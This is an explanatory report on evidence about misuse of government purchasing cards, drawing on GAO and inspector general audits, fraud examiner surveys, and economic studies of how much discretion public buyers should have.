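Lawsuits and insurance claims involve only misuse that someone has already noticed, so they can't show how common misuse is, but auditors can look for undetected cases. Much of the public evidence on purchasing cards comes from GAO, which published 17 reports and testimonies on federal cards between November 2001 and September 2006. Its later audits, published in 2008 and 2017, tested purchases across the government.

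### Audits of single agencies, 2001 to 2006

At first GAO examined one agency or military service at a time. Its auditors randomly sampled card purchases and looked for evidence that somebody had properly authorised each one and that somebody other than the cardholder had received the goods. The table gives GAO's estimates of how many purchases failed each test. For the military services, it shows the lowest and highest estimates among the sites.

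| Where | Report year | No proper authorisation | No independent receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, five sites | 2002 | 25–69% | 55–87% |
| Navy, four sites | 2002 | 80–98% | 58–67% |
| Air Force, four sites | 2002 | 69–87% | 53–68% |
| Homeland Security | 2006 | 45% | 63% |

These estimates have margins of error of up to 14 percentage points, and four or five sites are too few to represent a whole service. Still, GAO estimated that more than half the purchases at every one of the 13 military sites lacked evidence of independent receipt, and the figure was 87% at the worst Army site.

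Some goods had disappeared. The Department of Education couldn't find 241 computers and related items worth $261,500, according to GAO's 2004 testimony. Homeland Security was missing more than 100 laptops and 12 of 20 flat-bottomed boats. Card limits did little to contain possible losses. Sixty Navy cardholders each had a limit of $9.9 million, for a total of $594 million.

GAO also checked what the Defense Department did about the bad purchases GAO had reported. The military generally punished cardholders convicted of fraud. For 26 fraudulent or potentially fraudulent transactions worth more than $1.3 million, the Navy fired six cardholders, confined several servicemen for 14 to 60 months, and demanded repayment of more than $460,000.

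Lesser misuse usually went undisciplined. Of 120 cardholders who had made improper, abusive or questionable purchases, the department disciplined 20 and took no disciplinary action against 94. The other six cases were still under review or involved purchases that a written policy allowed. The department sent 33 of the 94 on a training course, but every cardholder has to take training anyway. Because GAO had already found these purchases, the share of cardholders disciplined, about one in six, gives a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that managers act on known misuse. However, GAO had picked the examples, and managers may have thought some of them defensible.

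By January 2004 the Defense Department had cut its purchasing cards from about 239,000 to 135,000 and tightened its rules. GAO expected such changes to reduce misuse but hadn't yet tested whether they worked.

### The government-wide audit of 2008

For its 2008 audit, GAO drew two random samples, each of 96 purchases made by executive agencies in the year to June 2006. One sample represented purchases above $50, and the other only those above $2,500, which was then the micro-purchase threshold.

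The auditors were fairly lenient about evidence, accepting, for example, an email or a colleague's initials on an invoice. For purchases above the threshold, though, they required advance approval and evidence that the cardholder had sought competing quotes or had a good reason not to.

| | Purchases above $50 | Purchases above $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Number represented | Over 16 million | Over 600,000 |
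| Value represented | Almost $14 billion | Nearly $6 billion |
| Failed authorisation | 15% (8–23%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| Failed independent receipt | 34% (25–44%) | 30% (21–39%) |
| Failed one or both | 41% (31–51%) | 48% (38–58%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide because the samples were small. The last row is less than the sum of the two above it because some purchases failed both tests. About 8% of purchases above $50 must have failed both.

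The larger purchases failed the authorisation test more often, but the test was also stricter for them. Ten of the 34 that failed lacked evidence of competition. One Army cardholder bought more than $12,000 of computer equipment, including cameras at $1,000 each, without documenting quotes from three sellers.

The auditors also chose 1,058 items that were valuable or easy to steal and asked the agencies for photographs showing the serial numbers. The agencies couldn't account for 458 of them, which had cost more than $1.8 million, out of $2.7 million for the whole selection. GAO considered these items lost or stolen, but an item also failed if the agency didn't send a photograph, so the agencies may still have had some of them.

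One Army purchase accounts for more than half of the missing items. It consisted of 16 sets of servers, with 256 items in total, and cost over $1.5 million. The Army sent a photograph of one set, without serial numbers. Without that purchase, agencies failed to account for 202 of 802 items, or 25% instead of 43%. Neither percentage describes government property in general, because the selection wasn't random.

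### Why a failed control isn't a fraud

The 41% is the share of purchases that failed, not of dollars, and a purchase could fail merely because nobody had initialled the packing slip. Multiplying it by $14 billion therefore wouldn't give the amount misused. GAO stated that it hadn't designed the audit to measure the extent of fraudulent, improper or abusive purchases and couldn't determine it.

A control test can flag a legitimate purchase and miss a fraudulent one. One purchase without a receipt in GAO's later audit was a $3.55 shipping charge. The agency had approved its monthly shipping in advance and had a list showing the charge, but had lost the receipt in an office move. By contrast, the Postal Service authorised every one of the postmaster's fraudulent dating subscriptions.

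GSA complained in 2008 that readers could easily misunderstand a "failure rate" that included appropriate purchases. GAO replied that without authorisation, an agency can't be adequately sure that a purchase was valid. Both points are reasonable, because the failure rate measures how often the agency lacked independent evidence about a purchase. That lack of evidence makes theft easier but doesn't show that anyone stole.

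GAO found most of its fraud cases by searching the banks' data for suspicious patterns, such as purchases from forbidden merchants, heavy year-end spending and repeated checks to one person. The searches flagged thousands of transactions, and the auditors reviewed documents for more than 550 of them. This is a good way to find fraud, but it can't show how common fraud is, because the auditors looked where they expected to find it.

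GAO's report lists ten cases as fraudulent or potentially fraudulent. In four of them, an outsider had apparently charged a cardholder's account. For example, a thief used a National Science Foundation card to spend $1,800 at a nail salon and a shop, and the cardholder disputed the charges and got the money back.

In another case, GSA itself bought continental breakfasts at $23 a head for 18 people at a three-day conference, and 16 of them also claimed the breakfast part of their travel allowance. GAO called the claims, worth $380, potentially fraudulent. GSA asked for the money back but said there was too little evidence that the travellers knew their claims were false. Payment records can show that the government paid for a breakfast twice, but not whether the traveller knew the claim was false.

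### The embezzlement that the controls missed

In the largest of the ten cases, a Forest Service purchasing agent embezzled more than $642,000 from the agency's national firefighting budget by writing convenience checks to her live-in boyfriend. The two shared a bank account and spent the money on gambling, car and mortgage payments, dinners and shopping.

A Forest Service employee began embezzling money by writing checks in October 2000. In August 2003 GAO published an audit that criticised the agency's purchasing card controls, but the embezzlement continued for another three years, until a whistleblower exposed it. The employee pleaded guilty to embezzlement and tax fraud in June 2007.

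A random sample would almost certainly have missed her. She wrote about 30 checks a year, and GAO's first sample contained 96 of more than 16 million purchases. The chance that it would include any of her checks was about one in 5,600. Random samples are useful for measuring common failures, such as missing signatures, but one that small is very unlikely to catch fraud by a single employee.

A targeted search would have been much more likely to find this fraud. In 2008 GAO searched for several patterns, including a large number of convenience checks to a single payee, which is what happened here. Someone outside her office would have had to run the search, because she was a card programme coordinator. GSA told GAO that its new contracts would require banks to give agencies images of cleared checks, so that a reviewer could see whom a cardholder had paid.

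### The 2017 audit of small purchases

GAO's next government-wide audit covered only micro-purchases, which at the time meant most purchases up to $3,000. The agencies it covered made more than 17 million of them in fiscal 2014. GAO examined 300, with 100 from the Defense Department, 100 from Veterans Affairs and 100 from all the other agencies combined, and weighted the results to represent the whole government.

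The auditors asked for a sales receipt, a written request or advance approval, and evidence that the approving official had accepted the charge after it reached the account. They estimated that 22% of purchases, plus or minus five points, lacked a complete version of at least one of these records. About 6% had a problem with the sales receipt, 12% with the request or advance approval, and 11% with the later approval.

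Veterans Affairs did better than the government as a whole, at 13%. Its staff used an online system that tracked each purchase from start to finish, which GAO thought might explain the difference. At two other agencies, officials had relied on their bank to store the approval records, but the bank's system kept them for only two years. GAO didn't count those purchases as failures because the bank had made the mistake.

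Some failures carried little risk. Of the 60 sampled purchases with incomplete records, 11 were on cards that pay for employees' commuting. These cards work only with certain transport merchants, and each has a monthly limit equal to the employee's benefit, so they are hard to use for personal shopping. The purchases failed because the department running the scheme had no formal procedure for approving charges afterwards.

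GAO estimated that 2% of micro-purchases were improper, based on five improper purchases in its sample. One was a $2 charge that an official approved by mistake, another was a split purchase, and the third was for uniform items that the requester, not the cardholder, had bought. Agencies couldn't produce any documents for the other two. GAO counted both as improper but couldn't judge whether they were fraudulent. It found no sign of fraud in the rest of the sample.

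A sample of 300 is still too small to rule out a low rate of fraud. Even if neither of the two undocumented purchases was fraudulent, a simple random sample of that size with no fraud would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or some 170,000 fraudulent purchases a year.

GAO also searched the year's data for suspicious purchases, checked the documents for 20 of them, and found none improper. A charge at a doughnut shop was for food on a Coast Guard vessel, and a PayPal payment bought two wigs that a doctor had requested for a patient at a veterans' hospital. At the housing department, some cardholders had the same names as the merchants they paid because they were housing inspectors, whom the department paid through card accounts.

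### Why the two audits don't show a trend

The overall failure rate fell from 41% in the 2008 audit to 22% in the 2017 audit, but the two figures measure different things.

| | 2008 audit | 2017 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Above $50, with no upper limit | Up to $3,000, with no lower limit |
| Main tests | Authorisation and independent receipt | Sales receipt, request and later approval |
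| Failed the main tests | 41% | 22% |
| No adequate request or authorisation | 15% | 12% |
| No independent receipt | 34% | 28%, where agency policy required it |

Most of the failures in 2008 were on the test for independent receipt. In 2017 GAO tested this separately and left it out of the 22%. The last two rows show the two tests that were similar in both audits. Their results changed much less, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

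Even the two figures for independent receipt aren't strictly comparable. In 2008 GAO tested every purchase for it, but in 2017 it tested only the 184 of 300 purchases for which the agency's own policy required it. In April 2014 the Agriculture Department replaced its requirement for independent receipt of purchases above $300 with a policy that only encouraged staff to separate duties, so cardholders there could then receive their own orders without failing the test.

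Incomplete records also make it hard to know what happened to the goods. Of the 97 Defense Department purchases that required someone other than the cardholder to receive the goods, 38 failed the audit's test of that requirement. The cardholder had received the goods in seven of those cases. In the other 31, the records were missing or inadequate, so a colleague may have checked the delivery without signing for it.

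The 22% also excludes the Interior Department, whose policy didn't require the second record. Interior couldn't provide that record for 17 of its 21 sampled purchases, so including it would have raised the rate.

GAO called the lack of evidence of fraud in 2017 an improvement on the past. This is plausible, because the government had fewer cards than at the peak in 2000, GSA had expanded its training, and Congress had passed the 2012 Act. When GAO searched the 2014 data for dating services, it found only a few charges, and the agencies had received refunds for them. But the 2008 audit did not estimate a fraud rate, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 2017 result. GAO also examined documents for 20 suspicious transactions in 2017, compared with more than 550 in 2008.

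### What inspectors general have reported since 2025

GAO's government-wide figures cover purchases made more than a decade ago. More recent evidence comes from inspectors general, who usually examine a single agency. In fiscal 2024, cardholders at the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) made 11,153 purchases worth about $5.1 million. For the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), the accounting firm Sikich tested 49 purchases that it considered high-risk.

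NARA's cards work only for an approved list of merchant categories. A cardholder who needs another category has to email the finance office. For 19 of the 24 such purchases in the sample, the emails didn't explain why the cardholder needed the category. NARA also had no procedure for removing a category afterwards. A card given access to food shops for one event could therefore keep it indefinitely, and the approved list would gradually become less restrictive.

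The auditors found another 20 breaches of card rules and guidance. In 11 cases there was too little evidence that the goods had arrived, and in seven NARA couldn't show when it had closed a cardholder's account. In the other two, someone other than the cardholder had apparently made the purchase. One employee had saved a colleague's card details in a personal account with an online shop, though the purchase seemed to be for work.

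Five more purchases had problems that a 2019 audit had also found: one included $6.47 of sales tax, two formed a split purchase, and two were on monthly statements that approving officials hadn't approved on time. NARA still hadn't carried out the 2019 recommendations on these problems, and its card guide dated from 2011. Such delays aren't unusual. GAO reported that 70 recommendations from inspectors general on agencies' purchase cards were still open in October 2015.

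None of the NARA findings describes a theft. Because the auditors picked high-risk purchases, the results don't show how common violations were among the other 11,000 or so purchases. The joint inspectors general project, which found no fraud in 1,255 high-risk purchases, has the same limitation.

Other recent reports are more reassuring but often involve less testing. For example, the Social Security Administration's inspector general rated the agency's card programme low-risk in 2026. A risk rating helps an inspector general decide where to send auditors, but it is weaker evidence than testing a sample of purchases. In a November 2025 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general was much more critical, but that audit covered travel cards.

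### Good records of unneeded purchases

Auditors can judge whether a file is complete much more easily than whether the office needed what it bought. In the 2017 audit, a cardholder hadn't kept adequate records for some iPad data plans. GAO still decided the purchases weren't improper, because the approving official had approved them. That official may have known who used the iPads, or may have signed without asking.

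Auditors can challenge a purchase more easily when they have something to compare it with. Four Defense Department cardholders bought civilian clothes for service members working at embassies, including suits and accessories from Brooks Brothers at about $2,300 a person. The department's rules allowed at most $860 a person for initial civilian clothing, so GAO could show that the spending was excessive.

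Some waste can be found only by checking whether goods were used after they were bought. Homeland Security bought thousands of ready-to-eat meals for staff responding to hurricanes Katrina and Rita. More than seven months later, the meals were in storage in El Paso, Texas. The purchase could have had a request, a receipt and a colleague's signature for the delivery, and an auditor who read only those records would have missed the waste.

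Other purchases are harder to judge, even when the auditor asks about them. GAO's list of abusive and wasteful purchases includes a mounted deer head, which was supposed to educate airmen about the local deer population, and $200 of Lego robots for teaching Navy engineers about robotics. The deer head is difficult to defend, but the robots might have been a cheap and effective way to teach. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the engineers what they had learned.

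## What surveys of fraud examiners show about expense fraud

GAO's random samples contained almost no proven thefts, so they can't show how much employees typically steal or how long they get away with it. Surveys of fraud examiners cover frauds that someone has already investigated. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, published the first edition of its survey in 1996 and has repeated it every two years since 2004.

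### How ACFE collects its cases

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is based on an online survey of certified fraud examiners, who described the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by deliberately misusing an employer's money or property. The examiner had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, which came from 143 countries and territories.

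ACFE asks each examiner only for their largest recent case, which pushes the reported losses up. If an examiner investigated false expense claims of $2,000, $5,000 and $90,000, only the $90,000 case enters the survey. About 59% of respondents had investigated more than five frauds in two years, so the survey leaves out most of the cases they knew about. The median loss is therefore the typical size of an examiner's largest recent case, although ACFE treats it as the cost of a "typical" fraud.

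### Expense claims and billing schemes

In an expense reimbursement scheme, an employee claims money back for invented or inflated business expenses. In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay an invoice for goods that are fictitious, overpriced or for personal use. The table compares the two, with some figures from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

| | Expense reimbursement | Billing |
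|---|---|---|
| Share of cases, 2026 | 13% | 21% |
| Median loss, 2026 | $36,000 | $90,000 |
| Median duration, 2026 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Loss per month, 2026 | $1,900 | $6,400 |
| Share of cases, 2024 | 13% | 22% |
| Median loss, 2024 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Expense frauds lasted longer than any other kind of theft in the 2026 edition, perhaps because $1,900 a month is easy to hide among genuine hotel and restaurant bills. The monthly figures closely match the median loss divided by the median duration, so they don't describe any particular case. Of the 169 expense frauds for which ACFE gives a fuller breakdown, a quarter cost $10,000 or less and a quarter cost $100,000 or more.

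The median expense loss and the median loss for all frauds both fell by 28% between the two editions, the latter from $145,000 to $104,000, so there is little sign that expense fraud in particular changed. Each edition also covers different cases, so the medians for rarer schemes can jump. The median for cash register frauds, for example, fell from $50,000 to $14,000, with only 52 cases in one edition and 62 in the other.

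### Where ACFE counts card misuse

The ACFE's classification, the Fraud Tree, has no branch for purchasing cards. An article in the Journal of Accountancy lists misuse of company credit cards as one way to carry out a billing scheme. Other kinds of card misuse probably belong elsewhere in the tree.

| What the employee does | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Buys herself headphones on the firm's card | Billing |
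| Pays for the headphones herself, then claims them as office equipment | Expense reimbursement |
| Takes home a monitor that the office needed | Theft of noncash assets |
| Chooses a supplier in return for a kickback | Corruption |
| Writes a convenience check to her boyfriend | Check and payment tampering |

The 21% of cases that involved billing therefore include some card misuse, as well as false invoices from shell companies that employees set up. Neither the $90,000 median for billing nor the $36,000 median for expense claims is a good estimate of what a dishonest cardholder takes.

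### How the frauds came to light

Examiners said tips had exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13% and automated monitoring of transactions or data only 3%. More than half the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and vendors.

Tips should be especially useful against false expense claims with genuine receipts. A colleague may know that a "client dinner" was a birthday party, but the restaurant bill wouldn't show that. Tips can also expose card misuse. *Uncovering a Fraud with No Good Rhyme or Reason*, from Fraud Conference News, describes an investigation of an assistant maintenance manager at an International Paper box plant. Someone had contacted the company's ethics helpline about possible misuse of his company credit card, and one of his managers found suspicious purchases.

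The 3% for automated monitoring probably understates what the software does, though it looks poor given that 49% of the organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. If a program flags a charge and an internal auditor investigates it, the examiner may credit the auditor. A $300 theft that a program catches in the first week is too small to be any examiner's largest case, and a charge that the bank declines never becomes a case.

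The examiners also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. In 33% of cases the organisation lacked the necessary controls, and in another 18% it lacked management review. In 19%, someone overrode a control, as when a director tells a clerk to pay his claim without a receipt.

### Losses by rank and number of people

Senior people and groups caused much larger losses than junior employees and people acting alone.

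| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Owners and executives kept their frauds going nearly three times as long as ordinary employees did, but their median loss was more than nine times as large. They must also have taken money faster, presumably because they controlled more of it. False expense claims appeared in 29% of frauds by executives and upper management, compared with 13% of all cases.

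Senior people also faced lighter punishment. Organisations dismissed 75% of the employees who committed fraud, 68% of the managers and 52% of the owners and executives. Only 2% of the employees went unpunished, compared with 12% of the owners and executives. In the deterrence condition *p* × *q* × *L* > *g*, executives therefore tend to have a larger gain *g* and a smaller chance *q* that anyone acts on a fraud once it is found. Part of the gap in punishment may arise because owners are hard to dismiss from their own firms.

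Groups took more money in the same time. Two people who split $125,000 equally would get $62,500 each, and three who split $324,000 would get $108,000 each, so sharing the money didn't usually leave them worse off than someone who stole alone. But some large frauds need several people from the start, and 62% of corruption cases, which tend to be costly, involved more than one person, so adding an accomplice wouldn't necessarily turn a $55,000 fraud into a $324,000 one.

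### Why lower losses don't prove that a control works

ACFE asked which of 18 anti-fraud controls each organisation had in place when the fraud occurred. Where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, the median loss was $84,000, 55% lower than the $186,000 where they didn't. With proactive data monitoring, the median loss was $70,000, 53% lower than the $150,000 without it. Organisations with monitoring detected frauds after a median of 9 months, compared with 16 months for those without it.

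On its web page for the report, ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection, but in places in the report itself it claims that having a control "reduced" losses by more than a third on average. The survey can't support that claim, because organisations with a control differ from the others in many ways.

An organisation with one control usually has several. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, including employee support programmes, which offer help such as counselling. Organisations with these programmes had a median loss 36% lower than the others but did not find frauds any sooner. Counselling may prevent some thefts, but much of the difference probably comes from other things these organisations do.

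Treating each difference as a separate effect also gives absurd results. If the effects were separate, a firm that introduced management review, data monitoring, surprise audits and a code of conduct would cut a $150,000 loss by 95%, to less than $8,000.

Management review was in place at 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 79% of larger ones, but the frauds in the two groups may also differ. If owners commit more of the frauds in small firms, that could explain high losses there, and a review by the owner's subordinates might change very little.

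A control can also change which frauds are discovered. Suppose three firms with monitoring software suffer one fraud each, of $10,000, $20,000 and $150,000, and detect all three. Three firms without the software suffer identical frauds but detect only the largest. The median known loss is $20,000 in the first group and $150,000 in the second, although both groups lost $180,000. A control that deters small thefts could instead raise the median, because the frauds that remain would be larger.

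Monitoring probably reduces losses somewhat, since earlier detection stops later thefts. If it brought detection forward by seven months, it would save about $13,300 on an expense fraud that costs $1,900 a month. A firm would do better to compare the price of the software with that figure than with a 53% cut in losses.

### Why the cases can't give a rate of fraud

ACFE's survey can't be used to calculate how common expense fraud is, because it gives neither the number of false claims nor the total number of claims. The 13% is a share of investigated frauds, so it doesn't mean that 13% of claims are false or that 13% of firms have a dishonest claimant.

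Even changes in that share can be misleading. Suppose examiners know of 100 frauds, 13 of which involve expense claims. If firms then get better at spotting false invoices and uncover 30 more billing schemes, the expense share falls to 10% without any change in expense fraud.

ACFE's survey excludes frauds that nobody noticed, investigations that didn't identify a culprit, and small thefts that a supervisor settled without calling an examiner. These missing cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones. In the 2024 edition, ACFE acknowledged that its cases were only a tiny percentage of all occupational fraud.

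### The claim that firms lose 5% of revenue

Both editions also report that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. This figure is the examiners' opinion rather than a calculation from the cases, and people who investigate fraud for a living may overestimate how common it is elsewhere. ACFE also has an interest in the subject and suggests using the report to sell fraud prevention to managers and clients.

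Under the estimate, a firm with revenue of $1 billion would lose $50 million a year to fraud. Among organisations of at least that size, the 2026 survey found a median loss of $145,000 per fraud and an average of about $1.8 million. Losing $50 million would therefore take about 345 frauds of the median size every year, or 28 of the average size. This is possible, because most frauds may stay hidden, but the survey contains no evidence for it.

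ACFE then applies the 5% to gross world product, about $111 trillion, and concludes that fraud costs more than $5.5 trillion a year. But the 5% is a share of revenue, which is larger than gross product. If a mill sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, the two firms have $4 of revenue but add only $3 to gross product. Applying the 5% to world revenue would therefore give more than $5.5 trillion, though either total is only as reliable as the opinion that the rate is 5%.

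A firm also cannot compare the 5% with the break-even loss rate for cards, because the 5% covers every kind of fraud and is a share of revenue, not of card spending.

### Theft by outsiders

ACFE's survey leaves out outsiders who act alone, such as a thief with a stolen card number. The Association for Financial Professionals, whose members manage organisations' cash and payments, covers these crimes in its yearly survey. In AFP (2026), 76% of the 465 treasury staff who responded said their organisations had experienced actual or attempted payments fraud in 2025. Checks were the most common target, reported by 58% of organisations, while 21% reported that corporate cards, including purchasing, travel and fleet cards, were a target.

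Most of this fraud came from outside. Among organisations that had experienced payments fraud, 70% reported fraudulent emails and 51% reported outsiders who used other methods, such as forged checks or stolen cards. Only 3%, or about 2% of everyone surveyed, reported an internal culprit. These figures cover all payment methods, so they don't measure employees' share of card fraud.

AFP's percentages are at least shares of organisations rather than of known frauds. But they include failed attempts as well as losses, and an organisation with one stolen card number counts the same as one with a hundred. AFP sent the survey to its members and prospective members, who may not be typical, and the bank that sponsored it sells fraud protection.

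Treasury staff may also miss much cardholder misuse. They watch bank accounts and payment instructions, where a forged check or a changed account number should stand out but a $120 coat that an employee bought on her company card wouldn't. If her supervisor notices the purchase and makes her repay the money, the treasurer may never hear about it.

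## Experiments and studies on giving buyers more discretion

Fraud surveys don't cover honest employees who overpay, such as one who pays $300 for a monitor that the office next door bought for $200. Tighter control might prevent this, because a reviewer might know the usual price. It might also raise prices, if suppliers charge more to customers whose approvals take months. Economists have tested both possibilities by comparing what buyers paid, or how their contracts turned out, under stricter and looser rules.

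All of these studies concern public buyers, so they can teach a private firm only so much. A government office often loses any money it doesn't spend by the end of the year, and its suppliers may be used to waiting for payment. A private firm can usually pay faster, and it can more easily promote a good buyer or dismiss a bad one. An effect found in a government office may therefore be larger or smaller in a firm, even if the cause is the same. Many of the contracts were also far larger than a typical card purchase.

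### Active and passive waste

In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) call waste active if the official who makes the decision benefits from it, and passive if not. Waste is active when a buyer overpays in return for a bribe, and passive when he overpays because red tape puts off the cheaper suppliers. The seller may profit in both cases.

The two are hard to tell apart in the records, because a $100 overpayment looks the same whether or not the supplier passed $50 of it back to the buyer. The economists got around this by studying how Italian public bodies bought standardised goods, for which a higher price shouldn't reflect higher quality. Consip, a national procurement agency, had begun negotiating prices that these bodies could use instead of dealing with their own suppliers.

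Suppose two offices each pay $300 for a monitor that costs $200 through the agency. One buyer takes a kickback from his supplier (active waste), so he has a reason to avoid the agency. The other gains nothing from the high price (passive waste), so he has good reason to switch. Bandiera and colleagues argue that if the bodies that pay the most are also the most likely to buy through the agency, passive waste must explain more of the price differences than active waste does.

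Passive waste made up an estimated 83% of all waste. Some bodies systematically paid more than others for equivalent goods, and the differences were related to how the bodies were governed.

The 83% figure comes from standard goods, whose prices are easy to compare. Corruption may well account for more of the waste in building work or consultancy, where a buyer can more easily explain a high price. Passive waste has several causes. If red tape drives up prices, simpler rules should help, but a buyer who doesn't know what a monitor costs won't bargain better with more freedom.

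Such a buyer needs a price for comparison. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, a later study of Consip, points out that public bodies can use the agency's published prices as a benchmark even when they buy elsewhere. Published prices may also discourage corruption, since they make an inflated price look suspicious.

A firm can also take the choice of supplier away from individual buyers. According to GAO, leading private companies manage up to 90% of their purchases centrally, by category of goods, and save 10% to 20% of total procurement costs. Such figures are rare for private firms, but bulk discounts could explain the savings, so they don't show whether reviewing each purchase saves money.

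### The experiment in Punjab

The best evidence on autonomy comes from a field experiment with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, described in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 600 procurement officers, who bought supplies for public offices in 26 districts, to receive more autonomy, a chance to earn bonuses, both, or neither.

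Officers normally needed approval from a government accounts office before the government would pay a supplier, and the office could ask for more documents or leave the request waiting. Officers in the autonomy group received some cash they could spend without the office's prior approval, and a fixed list of the documents the office could demand for their other purchases. The cash worked rather like a purchasing card with a low limit, because an officer could pay the seller at once.

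Officers whose purchases ranked well on value for money could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary, but the accounts office still had to approve each purchase in the usual way.

To compare prices fairly, the researchers concentrated on common, standardised items and recorded their features in detail. Otherwise, an officer who got a lower price by switching to thinner paper would have seemed to be bargaining better. Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality, while bonuses alone had little effect overall.

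The results depended heavily on the local accounts office. Some offices tended to hold back approvals until the end of the fiscal year, and the researchers used this habit to measure how obstructive each office was. Autonomy reduced prices most where the office caused long delays. Where the office approved purchases promptly, autonomy made little difference, but bonuses did reduce prices.

This pattern makes sense if each treatment helps only when it addresses the problem that keeps prices high. An officer with a slow accounts office may be unable to get a good price however hard he tries, because suppliers expect to wait for their money, and a bonus can't change that. An officer with a prompt accounts office can get a good price if he makes the effort, and a bonus gives him a reason to.

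Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of offices that happen to have different rules. Still, the officers presumably knew somebody was recording their prices, which may have kept some of them honest. A corrupt officer might also need more time than the experiment allowed to find a supplier willing to share the proceeds.

The experiment didn't test what happens when nobody checks at all. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a plain-language summary of the work, the researchers say that checking before payment is probably "doing more harm than good" in many places. They recommend giving buyers more autonomy and rigorously auditing purchases afterward.

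### The reviewer is also a delegate

The accounts office was supposed to protect the government from its procurement officers, so the government had delegated the checking as well as the buying. A reviewer also has his own interests and knows things his employer doesn't, such as whether a file sat on his desk for three months because it was incomplete or because he was busy with something else.

Some reviewers may hold up a purchase to extract a bribe. An honest reviewer can also have a reason to delay, because asking for one more document is safe for him. An auditor may blame him if he approves an overpriced order, but holding up a sensible order until June mostly hurts the supplier and the office that needs the goods.

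Penalties for careless approval can make this worse. If approving officials must help repay bad card charges, as GAO wanted, and also decide on purchases in advance, they have a reason to refuse anything unusual. To balance the incentive, the organisation would have to hold them responsible for delays too.

An approving official who signs everything unread is the opposite case, because he neither delays purchases nor prevents overpayment. Removing his approval would therefore change prices very little. Autonomy also had little effect on prices in the Punjab districts with prompt accounts offices, although those offices may have been careful as well as prompt.

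### Higher prices in Hungary

Discretion had the opposite effect in Hungary. In 2011 the government stopped requiring open auctions for contracts worth less than 25 million forints, about $90,000, except in construction. Below that value, a public body could choose three or more firms to invite and exclude all others. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, reports that about 3.5% of contracts were awarded this way before the reform and more than half afterwards.

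Szucs compared each winning price with the buyer's advance estimate of the contract's value. Near the threshold, prices were about 9% higher when buyers used the invitation procedure. This gap overstates the effect of discretion, because some agencies shrank their contracts to avoid an auction, and contracts bunched just below the threshold after the reform. Corrupt or incompetent agencies may have been especially keen to do this, and they might have paid too much even in an auction.

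Szucs separated the two effects by comparing contracts from before and after the reform and modelling which agencies would choose to avoid an auction. He estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 6% or 8%, depending on the method. The winning firms were also 10% to 12% less productive.

The number of bidders barely changed at the threshold, so a lack of bidders doesn't explain the higher prices, and an auditor who counted bids would have seen almost nothing wrong. A buyer who chooses all three firms can leave out the one that would have charged least.

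Politics seems to explain part of the demand for discretion. When a firm connected to the governing party took part, agencies were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of contract value to avoid an auction. The published version of the study, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), again finds higher prices, less productive contractors and an advantage for connected firms.

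In Szucs's 2017 simulations, however, the best threshold for requiring auctions was about 6 million forints, or $21,000, rather than zero. A low threshold can even help a little, because agencies that want to favour somebody shrink their contracts to get under it, so less public money goes to their chosen firms.

In *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Baranek and Titl (2024) found that favouring politically connected firms in the Czech Republic raised prices by 6% of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) examined Czech construction contracts around reforms in 2012 and 2016 and found that limiting discretion lowered final prices.

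Hoekman and Tas (2022), however, found in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes* that contract prices across 33 European countries were higher where authorities were more restrictive in practice. The strictness of the written law made no clear difference. This is only an association. For example, an authority that already paid high prices may have become stricter after a corruption scandal.

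### Slower contracts in the United States

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied the US "simplified acquisition threshold", which is well above the threshold for card purchases. Contracts below it follow a shorter procedure with less oversight. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011, so Carril could compare similar contracts under both sets of rules.

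Contracts under the stricter rules turned out worse. Carril looked at changes after signing, cost overruns, delays and cancellations, and at whether the office had signed the contract in the last days of the fiscal year. These measures don't capture whether the original price was fair, so an overpriced contract that ran smoothly would have scored well. However, for a set of technology contracts with separate quality ratings, his measures agreed with the ratings.

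Carril then built a model in which some officers share their agency's aims and others overpay through corruption or inefficiency. Strict rules stop the overpayment but impose paperwork on everyone. He estimated that the paperwork cost an average of $12,800 per contract and that officers who shared their agency's aims handled more than 82% of contracts. Given these estimates, the best threshold was $345,000.

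The estimate that 82% of officers are trustworthy comes from a model, not a direct count. It rests largely on the poorer results under strict rules, so it would change if those results had another cause.

The higher threshold also led agencies to award over 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million, apparently because offices went ahead with purchases that the paperwork had discouraged. In Carril's model, these contracts count as a benefit because the agencies valued them, whether or not taxpayers would have agreed.

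His estimate supports only a moderate increase. *OMB Proposes Procurement Law Changes to Support Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a note for contractors, describes a July 2025 proposal to raise the threshold for commercial products and services from $250,000 to $10 million over five years. The $10 million threshold would be 29 times the one Carril estimates to be best.

### When a review is worth its cost

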